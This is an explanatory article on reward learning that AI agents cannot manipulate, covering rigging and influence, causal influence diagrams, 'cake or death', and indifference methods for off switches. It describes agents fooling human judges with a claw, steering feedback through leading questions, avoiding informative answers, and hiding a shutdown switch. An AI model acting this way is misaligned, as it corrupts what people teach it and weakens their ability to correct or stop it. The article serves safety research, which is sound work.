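# Uninfluenceable reward learning and counterfactual oracles

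## Why a learner that acts can steer what it learns

Some artificial agents are designed to learn their goals from people. If an agent's reward learning is uninfluenceable, it treats its goal as a fact about the world that its actions can reveal but not change. A counterfactual oracle applies a related idea to a system that only answers questions. It is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing from the answer's effect on readers. The two designs address related problems. An AI system that learns people's values while acting among them can change the evidence it learns from, and a system that predicts events can change those events because people act on its predictions.

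Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward, and somebody has to supply the rule that assigns the numbers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how this usually goes: the designers write a simple rule, the agent finds some easy behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone meant, and the designers patch the rule. Learning the rule from human feedback is an attempt to escape that cycle, and it lets people correct the rule as the agent discovers new exploits. But the people who give the feedback are then part of the surroundings that the agent acts on.

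*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that was trained to grasp an object with a robot claw. Researchers inferred its reward from repeated human judgements of its behaviour, and the judges saw the scene from a single camera angle. The agent learnt to put the claw between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping, and never acquired the fine motor skills that grasping takes. The agent need not have planned this, since it began by acting randomly and training strengthened whatever the judges approved. The learning went wrong even though the judges wanted the same thing throughout, because their feedback stopped reflecting what they wanted.

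### Histories, policies and reward functions

Armstrong and colleagues give a notation for such situations. A *history* is the ordered record of the agent's actions $a$ and observations $o$: $h_m = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_m o_m$. A complete history, $h_n$, covers all $n$ steps. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action after each history, and $P(a \mid h_m, \pi)$ is the probability that the agent picks action $a$. The *environment* $\mu$ is everything the agent interacts with, people included, and $P(o \mid h_m a, \mu)$ is the probability that observation $o$ comes next. The agent usually does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior* $\xi$, which gives each candidate environment a probability $P(\mu \mid \xi)$. It uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as the history grows.

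A *reward function* $R$ defines the agent's goal by assigning a number $R(h_n)$ to each complete history. Textbooks more often assign a reward to each step, but here the number covers the whole episode. A *reward-learning process* $\rho$ uses a complete history, including everything people said and did, to give each candidate reward function a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ of being the right one.

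With these in place one can write down what a policy is worth to an agent that will be scored by whatever reward function it ends up with:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

The formula scores each complete history by the reward functions that the learning process would reach on that same history, then averages the scores, weighted by each history's probability under the policy. The history therefore affects both $R(h_n)$, the reward under a given reward function, and $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$, the probability that the process learns that function. An agent can raise $V$ through either. If the programmers had fixed $R$ beforehand, the agent could raise $V$ only through $R(h_n)$.

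### Learning first, or learning while acting

The simplest way to close the second route is to finish learning the reward function before optimising it. People give feedback, a program fits a reward function to it, and the designers freeze that function before an agent optimises it. The agent may still exploit mistakes in the frozen function, and a capable one might even tamper with the computer that runs it, but it can no longer change the function by influencing people's feedback. Armstrong and colleagues note that learning and optimising usually happen at different stages, but they study the agent with "one life", which does both at once. For such an agent, a person's feedback is both information about the goal and something the agent's actions can affect. Because the agent's score depends on that feedback, the agent's optimisation applies to it as it does to anything else that affects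 the score.

Many training procedures fall somewhere in between. In the online experiments of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), an agent acts under a learnt reward function. The experimenters periodically sample stretches of its behaviour, attach ratings or preferences to them, and use this feedback to update the reward function, which then guides the agent. A simulation supplied the ratings using the environment's true reward, so the agent had no person to mislead. If a person supplied them, the loop would be much like the one in the claw case. How well the formula for $V$ describes such a system depends on what the agent optimises. The agent gains directly from shaping its next reward function if it takes into account the one it will finally learn, but not if it considers only its present one.

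A reward function that is learned first and then frozen cannot take in anything people notice later, and an assistant working beside someone learns a good deal from the work itself. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains assistants for that setting, a game in which assistant and user act in a shared environment for a shared reward that the assistant is initially uncertain about. Separating learning from acting in time may also protect less than it seems to. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue that reward tampering is a danger whenever an agent takes its reward-maximising actions in the same environment that computes the rewards. They model the online case and expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, though they leave the details open.

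### A robot that may tidy or cook

In an invented example, a household robot can either tidy the house or cook a meal, and it asks its owner which to do. If the owner says "tidy", the robot adopts a reward function that gives 10 for a tidy house and 0 for a meal. If the owner says "cook", the reward function gives 1 for a meal and 0 for a tidy house. The robot always succeeds at the chosen job, so its reward will be 10 if the answer is "tidy" and 1 if it is "cook".

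The robot chooses how to word the question. A neutral question ("What would you like me to do?") gets "tidy" half the time, and the robot can expect

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5.$$

A leading question ("The house is a mess, shall I tidy it?") gets "tidy" nine times in ten:

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1.$$

A robot that maximises expected reward asks the leading question. It would do so even with a 3.5-point penalty for asking, because the question raises its expected reward by 3.6 points.

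Suppose the neutral question reveals what owners really want, and the leading question sways only some of the owners who want a meal. With the leading question, out of 100 owners, 50 want tidying and get it, 10 want a meal and still get one, and 40 want a meal but get a tidy house. Scored by what the owners wanted, the leading question is worth $(50 \times 10 + 10 \times 1 + 40 \times 0)/100 = 5.1$. Compared with the neutral question, it raises the robot's own score from 5.5 to 9.1 but lowers the owners' score from 5.5 to 5.1.

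The robot does not lie, and it does exactly what each owner says. One job carries ten times the reward of the other, and making the rewards equal would remove the robot's motive to steer the answer in this case. But the motive would return as soon as one job were easier than the other. If the robot burnt every second meal, the answer "tidy" would again lead to more reward. To correct for that in advance, the designers would have to know how much reward the robot could get under every goal it might learn.

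### Causal influence diagrams

The example is small enough to settle by arithmetic. For larger systems, where nobody has the numbers, researchers draw *causal influence diagrams*. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them to predict what an objective will encourage a trained system to do. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds its formal argument on these diagrams, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, deception and recommendation systems that polarise their users among the applications of the wider family of models.

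A diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. *Decision nodes*, usually squares, stand for the agent's choices. *Utility nodes*, usually diamonds, hold the numbers whose sum the agent maximises. Everything else is a *chance node*, drawn as a circle. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one thing may causally affect another. An arrow into a decision node, often dotted, is instead an *information link*, which marks something the agent can observe when it chooses. The agent's choice may depend only on what it can observe. A person's true wishes, for example, appear as a node with no link to any decision, because the agent can't observe them.

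Most arguments about reward learning rely on two rules for reading these diagrams. The first is that influencing a variable can be a means to reward only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility, that is, a path that follows the arrows all the way. The path needs both its parts, from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the utility. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) at first asked only whether an agent would gain from controlling the variable. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about, which is why the path has to start at a decision.

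*Agent Incentives* contains a proof of this rule for diagrams with a single decision. The definition behind it is a thought experiment. Let the decision $D$ act on the variable $X$ alone, leave everything else as it would have been, and see whether expected utility changes. In symbols, there is an incentive to control $X$ when, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D],$$

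where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results if $X$, and only $X$, responds as though the decision had been $d$. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ stays the same whatever $d$ is. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, a change in $X$ makes no difference to $U$. Either way the two sides are equal and the incentive is absent.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the rule to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so opinions lie on a path from decision to utility. The system may gain by making the user more emotional and so more predictable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose instead rewarding the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, which takes opinions off that path. This works only if the model's predictions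 don't reflect the influence of earlier posts, so they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time.

A diagram can establish only that an instrumental goal is absent, as Everitt and colleagues warn in their work on reward tampering. An arrow means that one variable may depend on another, but under the actual probabilities it may not. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, and it is reliable only if the person who drew it got the causal relations right. Even with no incentive to change opinions, the redesigned recommender could still shift them as a side effect.

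The second rule applies when there are paths from the variable to a utility, but all of them pass through the agent's own later actions. Influencing the variable can then help the agent only by making the variable more informative about something else. Everitt and colleagues had illustrated the underlying distinction in 2019 with a fitness tracker. A program recommends how many calories a user should eat, aiming to improve the user's fitness, but it sees only a step count. More exercise would raise fitness directly. Better tracker firmware would also help, but only because a more accurate step count leads to a better recommendation. Falsely inflating the step count would achieve nothing, since fitness depends on the count only through the program's advice.

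In a diagram of the tidying robot, arrows run from the wording of the question to the answer, from the answer to the learnt reward function, and from there to the reward. The robot's later choice of job is not on this path, so the second rule does not apply and a change in the answer can raise the reward directly. Suppose we redraw the diagram so that the reward depends on the job and on what the owner really wants, which is a chance node that also affects the answer. The answer can now affect the reward only through the choice of job, so the robot has to treat it as evidence. After a leading question, "tidy" comes from 50 owners who want tidying and 40 who do not, so the chance that tidying is right is 50/90, or about 0.56. The robot still tidies, but it values the leading question at only 5.1, as the owners would, so it asks the neutral question, which it values at 5.5.

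That good result requires a robot that knows how leading questions sway people. A robot that took every answer as sincere would have no reason to prefer either wording, and whenever it happened to use the leading one, it would serve 40 out of 100 owners wrongly. The motive to gather information can also cause harm by itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe an agent that forcibly interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

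Some designs use a *twin diagram*, which draws an actual and a hypothetical world side by side. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) describes how the diagram connects both worlds to the same background variables. In reward learning, an agent in the hypothetical world can follow a fixed, unoptimised policy, and the reward function learnt there can then score the real agent's actions in the actual world.

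Armstrong and colleagues call a reward-learning process uninfluenceable when it amounts to learning about a reward function that the environment fixes. They acknowledge that designers of such a process have to settle a great deal in advance, because an agent can almost certainly steer a learning process that people can modify while it runs.

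## Early value learners and the motive to bias learning, 2011 to 2017

The formula for $V$ has the same form as a decision rule that Dewey (2011) proposed in *Learning What to Value*, nine years before Armstrong and colleagues' paper. Dewey wanted an alternative to reinforcement learning. According to *Value learning*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, he argued that an agent built to maximise one specific reward can end up far from what people value. He proposed instead to give the agent a pool of possible reward functions, which he called utility functions, and a rule that assigns each a probability given the history so far. Several years later, *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, still recommended Dewey's paper as the main work on value learning in AI safety.

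In the notation of the previous section, an agent that has seen the history $h_m$ picks the action

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m a) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n)\, R(h_n).$$

*Value learners & wireheading* explains that, for each possible future, the agent weights the reward functions by the probabilities they would have if that future came to pass. This is sensible, since what a learner finds out tomorrow should count in judging what it does tomorrow. But, as with $V$, the agent's own actions are part of $h_n$ and so affect the weights $P(R \mid h_n)$. Whether this does harm depends on how the weights are determined, which the formula doesn't specify.

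### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed the harm in a 2012 blog post, *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the possibilities that it should bake people cakes and that it should kill them. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for each cake, and the other gives 1 for each death. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before doing either, it can ask its programmer which reward function is correct without losing any reward, and the answer will settle the question permanently.

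An agent that does not ask will kill, because three deaths are worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ to it and one cake only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. Should it ask? In an early formulation of value learning, the agent took the weights from its beliefs at the moment of choosing, so both functions kept a weight of 0.5 in every future it considered. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake a cake, which it values today at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it values today at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth

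$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 1,$$

and the agent keeps quiet, since silence is worth 1.5. It judges its better-informed future self by its present values, and by that standard the future self will sometimes waste an opportunity.

Dewey's rule, read carefully, avoids this mistake. In the future where the programmer says "cake", the cake function has weight 1, so the cake counts in full, and in the future where the programmer says "death", the deaths count in full. Asking is now worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$, which is more than 1.5, so the agent asks.

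Now suppose the agent can work out from earlier observations that the programmer would say "cake". Asking would then certainly lead to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves the weights at 0.5 each, so three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent therefore kills three people without asking, even though it knows what the programmer would have said. It gains by not asking because its learning rule changes the weights when it hears the answer but not when it predicts it. Armstrong later compared this to plausible deniability.

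The agent can also have a motive to seek an answer rather than avoid one. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 and silence 1.5, so it would give up nearly 1.5 units of reward to hear something it already knew. Armstrong and colleagues later listed both refusing to learn and "learning" known facts among the pitfalls of learning a reward function while acting on it.

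A reader of the 2012 post objected that an agent which knows the answer will be "cake" must know that it lives in the world where cake is right. Armstrong replied that an agent which never asks is in a third world, where no answer exists, rather than in either of the worlds where the programmer answers. The reader then suggested defining a world by what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow. Such a world includes a fact about what the programmer would say, whether or not anyone asks, which seems to remove the problem. Bostrom's image of the right values written down in a sealed envelope has the same structure.

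Armstrong returned to the example in 2016 with *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, where the agent chooses whom to ask. There are 100 people called Harry, who will all answer "Cake!", and one called Gertrude, who will answer "Death!". Killing is again the easier job. With the same numbers as before, asking any Harry is worth 1 and asking Gertrude is worth 3. An agent that accepts whatever answer it receives will therefore seek out Gertrude, without anyone lying or being pressed to change their mind.

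Other methods of biasing learning are harder to spot. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent could question people when they are tired, or use a word in a slightly different sense from theirs. It could also exploit the trolley problem. People react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally alike, so an agent that generalises from simple examples could present whichever case produces the lesson it wants. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, a 2014 post, Armstrong suggests that an agent could steer its values without involving people, just by choosing the order in which it processes its evidence. Programmers would struggle to notice, because a capable agent may foresee the results of its updating better than they do.

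### A condition on how beliefs about values may move

What would a learner without this motive look like? Armstrong took his answer from ordinary beliefs about facts. Suppose an agent believes a hypothesis $H$ with probability $P(H)$ and is about to observe either $o$ or its opposite. Averaged over the two, its future probability is

$$P(H \mid o)P(o) + P(H \mid \neg o)P(\neg o) = P(H).$$

An observation may change an agent's belief a lot, but the agent cannot expect the belief to rise or fall on average. If it did, it should have changed the belief already. Armstrong requires the same of beliefs about values and calls this "conservation of expected ethics". For every reward function $R$ and every action $a$, the probability the agent expects to assign to $R$ after taking $a$ must equal the probability it assigns to $R$ now.

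An agent that does not know what its programmer will say meets the condition. Asking will move its probability for "cake" from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 with equal chance, so the expected value stays at 0.5. The silent killer violates the condition, because asking would certainly move its probability for "cake" from 0.5 to 1. Under the condition, an agent that foresees the answer must already give "cake" a probability of 1. It then bakes the cake and gets a utility of 1 whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

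This condition turned out to be too weak. In *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* (2014), and again in the 2015 paper, Armstrong considers an agent that can make either three of one thing or one of the other, but won't learn which is the easy one until later, before it acts. It will then make three of the easy thing, at a weight of 0.5, so it expects 1.5. Suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the right job is the hard one. If it listens, it will make one of the hard thing, at a weight of 1, so it expects only 1. It therefore prefers not to listen. But cake and death are symmetric here, so the expected probability of "cake" is 0.5 whether it listens or not, and the agent satisfies the condition.

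What the news does change is a conditional probability. The chance that cake is right *given that cake is hard* goes from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it holds given any fact $h$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(R \mid h, a)\big] = P(R \mid h).$$

If an agent knows that listening would teach it that the hard job is the right one, it must then believe this even if it doesn't listen. Refusing to listen no longer helps, because the agent will do the hard job either way.

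Armstrong argues that this, together with Dewey's decision rule, is enough to ensure that an agent never avoids learning about its values when it has to give up nothing to do so. The agent also wants to learn its values only because knowing them improves its decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would have no reason to learn them. Designers might prefer an agent with an extra incentive to learn, at least early on, but such an agent would have a reason to avoid, for instance, someone likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because it would lose some of the certainty it had been rewarded for gaining.

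Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that satisfied the stronger condition, and he suspected that requiring it for *every* fact $h$ might be too strict to be useful.

In 2016 he and Jan Leike presented a paper on the problem, *Towards Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, at a machine learning workshop. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, describes the paper as a study of the incentives of an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it, and says it offers some ways to reduce the agent's incentive to manipulate the learning. The main conference that year included work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person teaches the agent through demonstrations chosen to be instructive.

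A reader of a later post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, asked whether the agent could instead choose its action by its current estimate of the reward function and update the estimate only after seeing the result. The reader thought that systems trained on human preferences already worked roughly this way, and that such an agent might be safe even if its learning was biased. That seems right for an agent that looks no further than its next update. But an agent that plans beyond the update and judges the whole plan by its current estimate has the same problem as the agent in the first version of cake or death, where silence was worth 1.5 and asking was worth 1. The proposal therefore removes the motive to seek a convenient reward function, but it gives a far-sighted agent a motive to keep the one it has.

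### Indifference

Armstrong's other approach was to leave the learning rule alone and use compensating rewards to make the agent indifferent to what it learns. It grew out of his 2010 work on a different problem. An AI system with an off button has a reason to seize the button before doing anything that might make people press it. He proposed changing the system's values so that it would rate being shut down exactly as highly as continuing to run. The alternative was to make the system believe that nobody would ever press the button, but that belief is hard to define, and planting false beliefs in a very capable system could have unforeseen effects.

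Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sort later methods by three aims. The first is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second is to make the agent behave as if some event could never happen. The third is to have the agent change from one reward function to another without resisting or preparing for the change. Part of the methods' appeal is that designers don't need to understand the reward function in detail, because the methods add and subtract quantities computed from it.

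Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. It gives wristbands at the door to customers it judges to be adults, and later it serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are adults, and a customer's appearance correctly indicates whether they are an adult two times in three. The robot loses 1 unit of reward if it asks for identification. A human checks one customer in a hundred, corrects any wrong wristband decision and deducts 1 from the robot's reward for it. At the bar, the robot gains 1 for a drink served to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for a drink served to someone without.

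If the robot were rewarded only for its work at the door, it would give wristbands to the people who look like adults. Under the combined reward, it gives everyone a wristband, because that earns 0.99 per customer and selecting by appearance earns about 0.50. The robot can then sell a drink to nearly everyone, and the fines are rare.

**Rewards that depend on an event.** The solution is to tie the reward for drinks to something the robot cannot influence. The reward could depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identification, which is equivalent to whether the customer is an adult. But then the reward no longer depends on the actual wristband, and people may want to use wristbands to control the robot. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore also describe a reward that counts drinks only for the customers a human checks, positively for adults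 and negatively for minors. The robot has no influence over who gets checked. Since the check corrects the wristband, the robot gets no extra reward for drinks by handing out extra wristbands. At the bar, it still serves people according to their wristbands.

**Acting as if an event could not happen.** Suppose a coin will land heads or tails, and an agent receives the same fixed reward whatever it does if the coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, just like an agent that is certain of tails, because a bet that loses on heads costs it nothing. In general, let $Z$ be the event to ignore, and replace the reward by a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens. The value of a policy becomes

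$$c\,P(Z) + P(\neg Z)\,V_{\neg Z}(\pi),$$

where $V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$ is what the policy would be worth to an agent convinced that $Z$ is impossible. If the agent cannot affect $P(Z)$, everything here except $V_{\neg Z}(\pi)$ is fixed, so both agents rank all policies alike.

Let $Z$ be the event that no human checks the customer. The robot then acts as if a check always follows. Giving everyone a wristband would bring a fine for every minor and a drink sold to every adult, for a total of $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. Going by looks would bring a fine one time in three and the same drinks, for a total of $-1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6$. The robot therefore goes by looks, even though 99 of every 100 customers will go unchecked. The condition on $P(Z)$ is essential because, as *Utility vs Probability* explains, the choice of zero for the reward matters if the agent can make the event more or less likely. An agent that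 could bring about $Z$ would do so whenever $c$ was more than it could earn otherwise.

**Changing from one reward function to another.** This is the aim closest to learning, and it uses a compensating payment. Take the household robot again. It is now rewarded for tidying and expects to earn 10 by evening. If its owner presses a switch, it will be rewarded for cooking instead, and expects to earn 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the owner presses the switch, and suppose the robot can change $p$, perhaps by hiding the switch behind the sofa. It expects

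$$10(1-p) + 1 \times p = 10 - 9p,$$

so it hides the switch. Now add a payment $C$, which the robot receives only if the change takes place:

$$10(1-p) + (1 + C)p = 10 + (C - 9)p.$$

The robot stops caring about $p$ exactly when $C = 9$, that is, when the payment makes up the difference between what tidying would have brought and what cooking will bring. Had cooking been worth 15, the payment would have been $-5$, a charge that takes away the motive to get the switch pressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke write the general payment as

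$$C = V^*(R, h) - V(R', \pi, h),$$

where $h$ is the history up to the change. The first term is the most the agent could have expected under the old reward function $R$ had it stayed in force, and the second is what the agent expects under the new function $R'$, given its own policy $\pi$.

Because the compensatory reward depends on $h$, the robot has no incentive to prepare for the change. Suppose it expects the switch and could spend the morning buying groceries, which would lower the value of tidying from 10 to 9 and raise the value of cooking from 1 to 4. If the compensatory reward were fixed at 9, shopping would bring $4 + 9 = 13$ and tidying $1 + 9 = 10$, so the robot would go shopping. If that reward is calculated at the moment of the change, shopping reduces it to $9 - 4 = 5$ and brings only $4 + 5 = 9$ in total, so the robot keeps tidying as though no change were coming. After the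 change, it has already received the compensatory reward, so it cooks as well as it can. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this holds in general for agents that maximise expected reward. If the reward of their wristband robot changes between the door and the bar, the robot gives wristbands to people who look like adults and then serves anyone wearing one.

### What an indifferent agent has no reason to do

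The compensatory reward also removes motives that people would want the robot to keep. The household robot expects 10 whether or not its owner can reach the switch, so it has no reason to hide the switch or to repair it. It would pull out the switch's wire if that helped with a tidying job worth 0.1. Armstrong concedes that an indifferent system might dismantle its off button for raw materials. He also repeats two objections from a 2015 companion paper on corrigibility, which means cooperating with people's attempts to correct a system. An indifferent agent may let the machinery that updates its values fall into disrepair, and it may build other agents that lack that machinery.

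The robot is also reckless with things it will value later. If wrecking the kitchen would raise the value of tidying from 10 to 10.1 and lower the value of cooking to 0, the compensatory reward would rise to 10.1 and the robot would wreck the kitchen. Armstrong accepts this consequence of the design because an agent that protected its future interests would be planning for the change, but he acknowledges that the recklessness may be undesirable.

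The agent also has no reason to end up with the *right* reward function. Armstrong proves that if it can choose which of two new functions it will receive without setting back its present goal, it is indifferent between them. If an owner who wants dinner pressed the button for laundry by mistake, the robot would gain nothing by pointing this out. It would also value a neutral question and a leading one equally, whereas the robot that treated its owner's wishes as an unknown fact preferred the neutral one. For this reason, Armstrong calls indifference a partial solution, and considers making an agent's values converge on ones that are good for people a much bigger problem.

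The cancellation also requires an exact payment. If the designers set it at 8 instead of 9, the household robot would expect $10 - p$ and would again have a reason to hide the switch. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the calculation use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. They also note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the payment from its own program. To make the payment more stable, they suggest leaving a small fraction of the new reward uncancelled, which they think would probably not disturb the agent's behaviour. In their conclusion, they hope for methods that go beyond indifference and produce agents that actively help people guide them towards better rewards.

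A comment under *Proper value learning through indifference* gives a practical reason to settle for indifference instead of defining the right reward function as a fact that the agent cannot influence. The reason is that the system would have to be very advanced already to define such a fact safely. While the system is immature, it is much easier to point to an input field where people enter its goal, and the payments are a way to stop the system from tampering with the field.

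## Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning, 2017 to 2021

In cake or death, the agent that foresaw the answer "cake" kept quiet, which changed what it could expect to learn. By 2017 Armstrong was calling this *rigging* the learning process. He used *influence* for a subtler fault, in which the agent doesn't change the expected result but changes which result it gets in which circumstances. The agent that refused to hear that the harder job was the right one had this fault. Between 2017 and 2021, Armstrong and his co-authors defined both ideas precisely and worked out how they are related.

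### A goal settled before the agent acts

The definitions began in the usual language of reinforcement learning. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, described reward learning using a *POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process). In this model, the world is always in some state, and each action moves it to a new state with certain probabilities. The agent sees only an observation, which may leave it unsure of the state. Armstrong told a reader that the notation added nothing to earlier versions and was meant for later posts.

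One of those posts, *Uninfluenceable agents*, starts from the idea that the result of learning should depend only on an outside fact that the agent can't control. Armstrong's first definition required the right reward function to depend only on the initial state of the world. All the agent's uncertainty about its goal would then be uncertainty about the world before it acted.

This was incomplete, because the same situation can have more than one model. In Armstrong's example, an agent can either wait for a person to confirm the right reward function or draw one at random. Both actions give the result 0 or 1 with equal chance. Suppose there are two jobs, each worth 10 under its own reward function and nothing under the other. An agent that stays uncertain expects 5 from either job, but an agent that picks the reward function by coin flip expects 10. If the person is slow to answer, the agent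 may therefore prefer the coin flip to waiting to learn the right function.

A definition should accept a process that counts only the person's confirmation and reject one that also counts the random draw. But one can model both the person's answer and the result of the draw as determined by a single hidden bit, present from the start. In that model the draw reveals a fact about the initial state, so the process that counts it also passes the test. No observation could refute the model, because the agent takes only one of the two actions and sees 0 or 1 equally often after either.

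The models differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which *Counterfactuals on POMDP* makes precise. Suppose the agent drew at random and saw 1. The probability that it would have seen 0 if it had waited is 0.5 in the original model but zero in the hidden-bit model, where the bit is already known to be 1. Models that also assign the same probabilities to such counterfactuals are *counterfactually equivalent*. Under Armstrong's 2017 definition, a learning process is uninfluenceable if, in some counterfactually equivalent model, the reward function depends only on the initial state. Waiting for the person meets this definition, but the random draw does not.

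In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Armstrong (2018) showed that such rewriting is always possible to some extent. Over any finite number of turns, every POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to a deterministic one in which only the initial state is random. An agent that doesn't know the future then doesn't know which deterministic world it is in.

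### The formal definitions

In their 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues replace the POMDP with the more general histories, environments and priors in the formula for $V$. They define a reward-learning process $\rho$ only by the probabilities $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$. This definition includes many processes that people wouldn't call learning, such as an agent writing down its own reward function and then reading it.

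Starting with a prior and updating it on evidence does not rule out such cases. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal account of the paper, gives the example of a coin that someone has tossed and left on a rock. An agent will visit the coin in an hour and wants to know which side will be up an hour after that. It initially gives each side a probability of one half and will update to whichever side it sees last. But the agent may turn the coin over during its visit, and then it "learns" whichever side it chose.

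To define learning that depends on facts, Armstrong and colleagues introduce a second rule, $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions given the *environment* instead of the history. It states what the right reward function would be in each world the agent might inhabit. The agent never sees the environment directly, but its history tells it which environments are likely. The process $\rho$ is **uninfluenceable** for the prior $\xi$ if there is some $\eta$ such that, for every reward function $R$ and every complete history $h_n$,

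$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The history appears on the right-hand side only in $P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$, the agent's belief about which world it is in. The agent's actions can therefore change its beliefs about the correct reward function only by providing evidence about the world.

The definition of unriggable requires an average of reward functions. One can average these just as one averages numbers: $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ is the reward function that gives each history the mean of its scores under $R$ and $R'$. After a complete history, the agent's *expected reward function* is

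$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

The process $\rho$ is **unriggable** for $\xi$ if, from every partial history $h_m$, the average

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is **riggable**.

### Why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable

Suppose $\rho$ is uninfluenceable, and ask how probable the agent expects $R$ to be at the end if it follows policy $\pi$ from now on. By the definition, one can replace $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ with the sum over environments:

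$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The factor $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ does not involve the history, so it can move outside the sum over histories:

$$\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu) \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The inner sum is the average of what the agent will later believe about $\mu$. Beliefs about facts cannot rise or fall on average, so it equals the present belief $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$, which leaves

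$$\sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The resulting expression does not contain $\pi$, so the expected probability of each reward function is the same under every policy, and so is the average of the reward functions.

The derivation also relies on the fact that an agent that knows what it did and saw learns nothing more about the world from knowing the policy behind its actions. This follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a history is the probability of the observations given the actions, which depends on the environment, multiplied by the probability that the agent would choose those actions, which depends on its policy. The second factor is the same for every environment, so it cancels when the agent compares environments.

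If a process is unriggable, one can say what its expected reward function is at any moment, and not only at the end. After a partial history $h_m$ it is the average above, for any choice of $\pi$. For every action $a$ it satisfies

$$e_\rho(h_m, \xi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o, \xi).$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. The classic example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which may go up or down with each bet but has an expected change of zero. Armstrong had earlier called the martingale condition conservation of expected ethics. The condition fails in the example of the coin on the rock, because the agent cannot state a probability for heads until it has decided whether to turn the coin over.

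*Learning and manipulating learning* explains that when an agent's belief is a martingale, the agent can still change the variance of what it will believe, but not the expectation. If the agent can only look at the coin or leave it alone, looking makes it certain of one reward function or the other, and not looking keeps its belief in each at one half.

### A child who asks a parent

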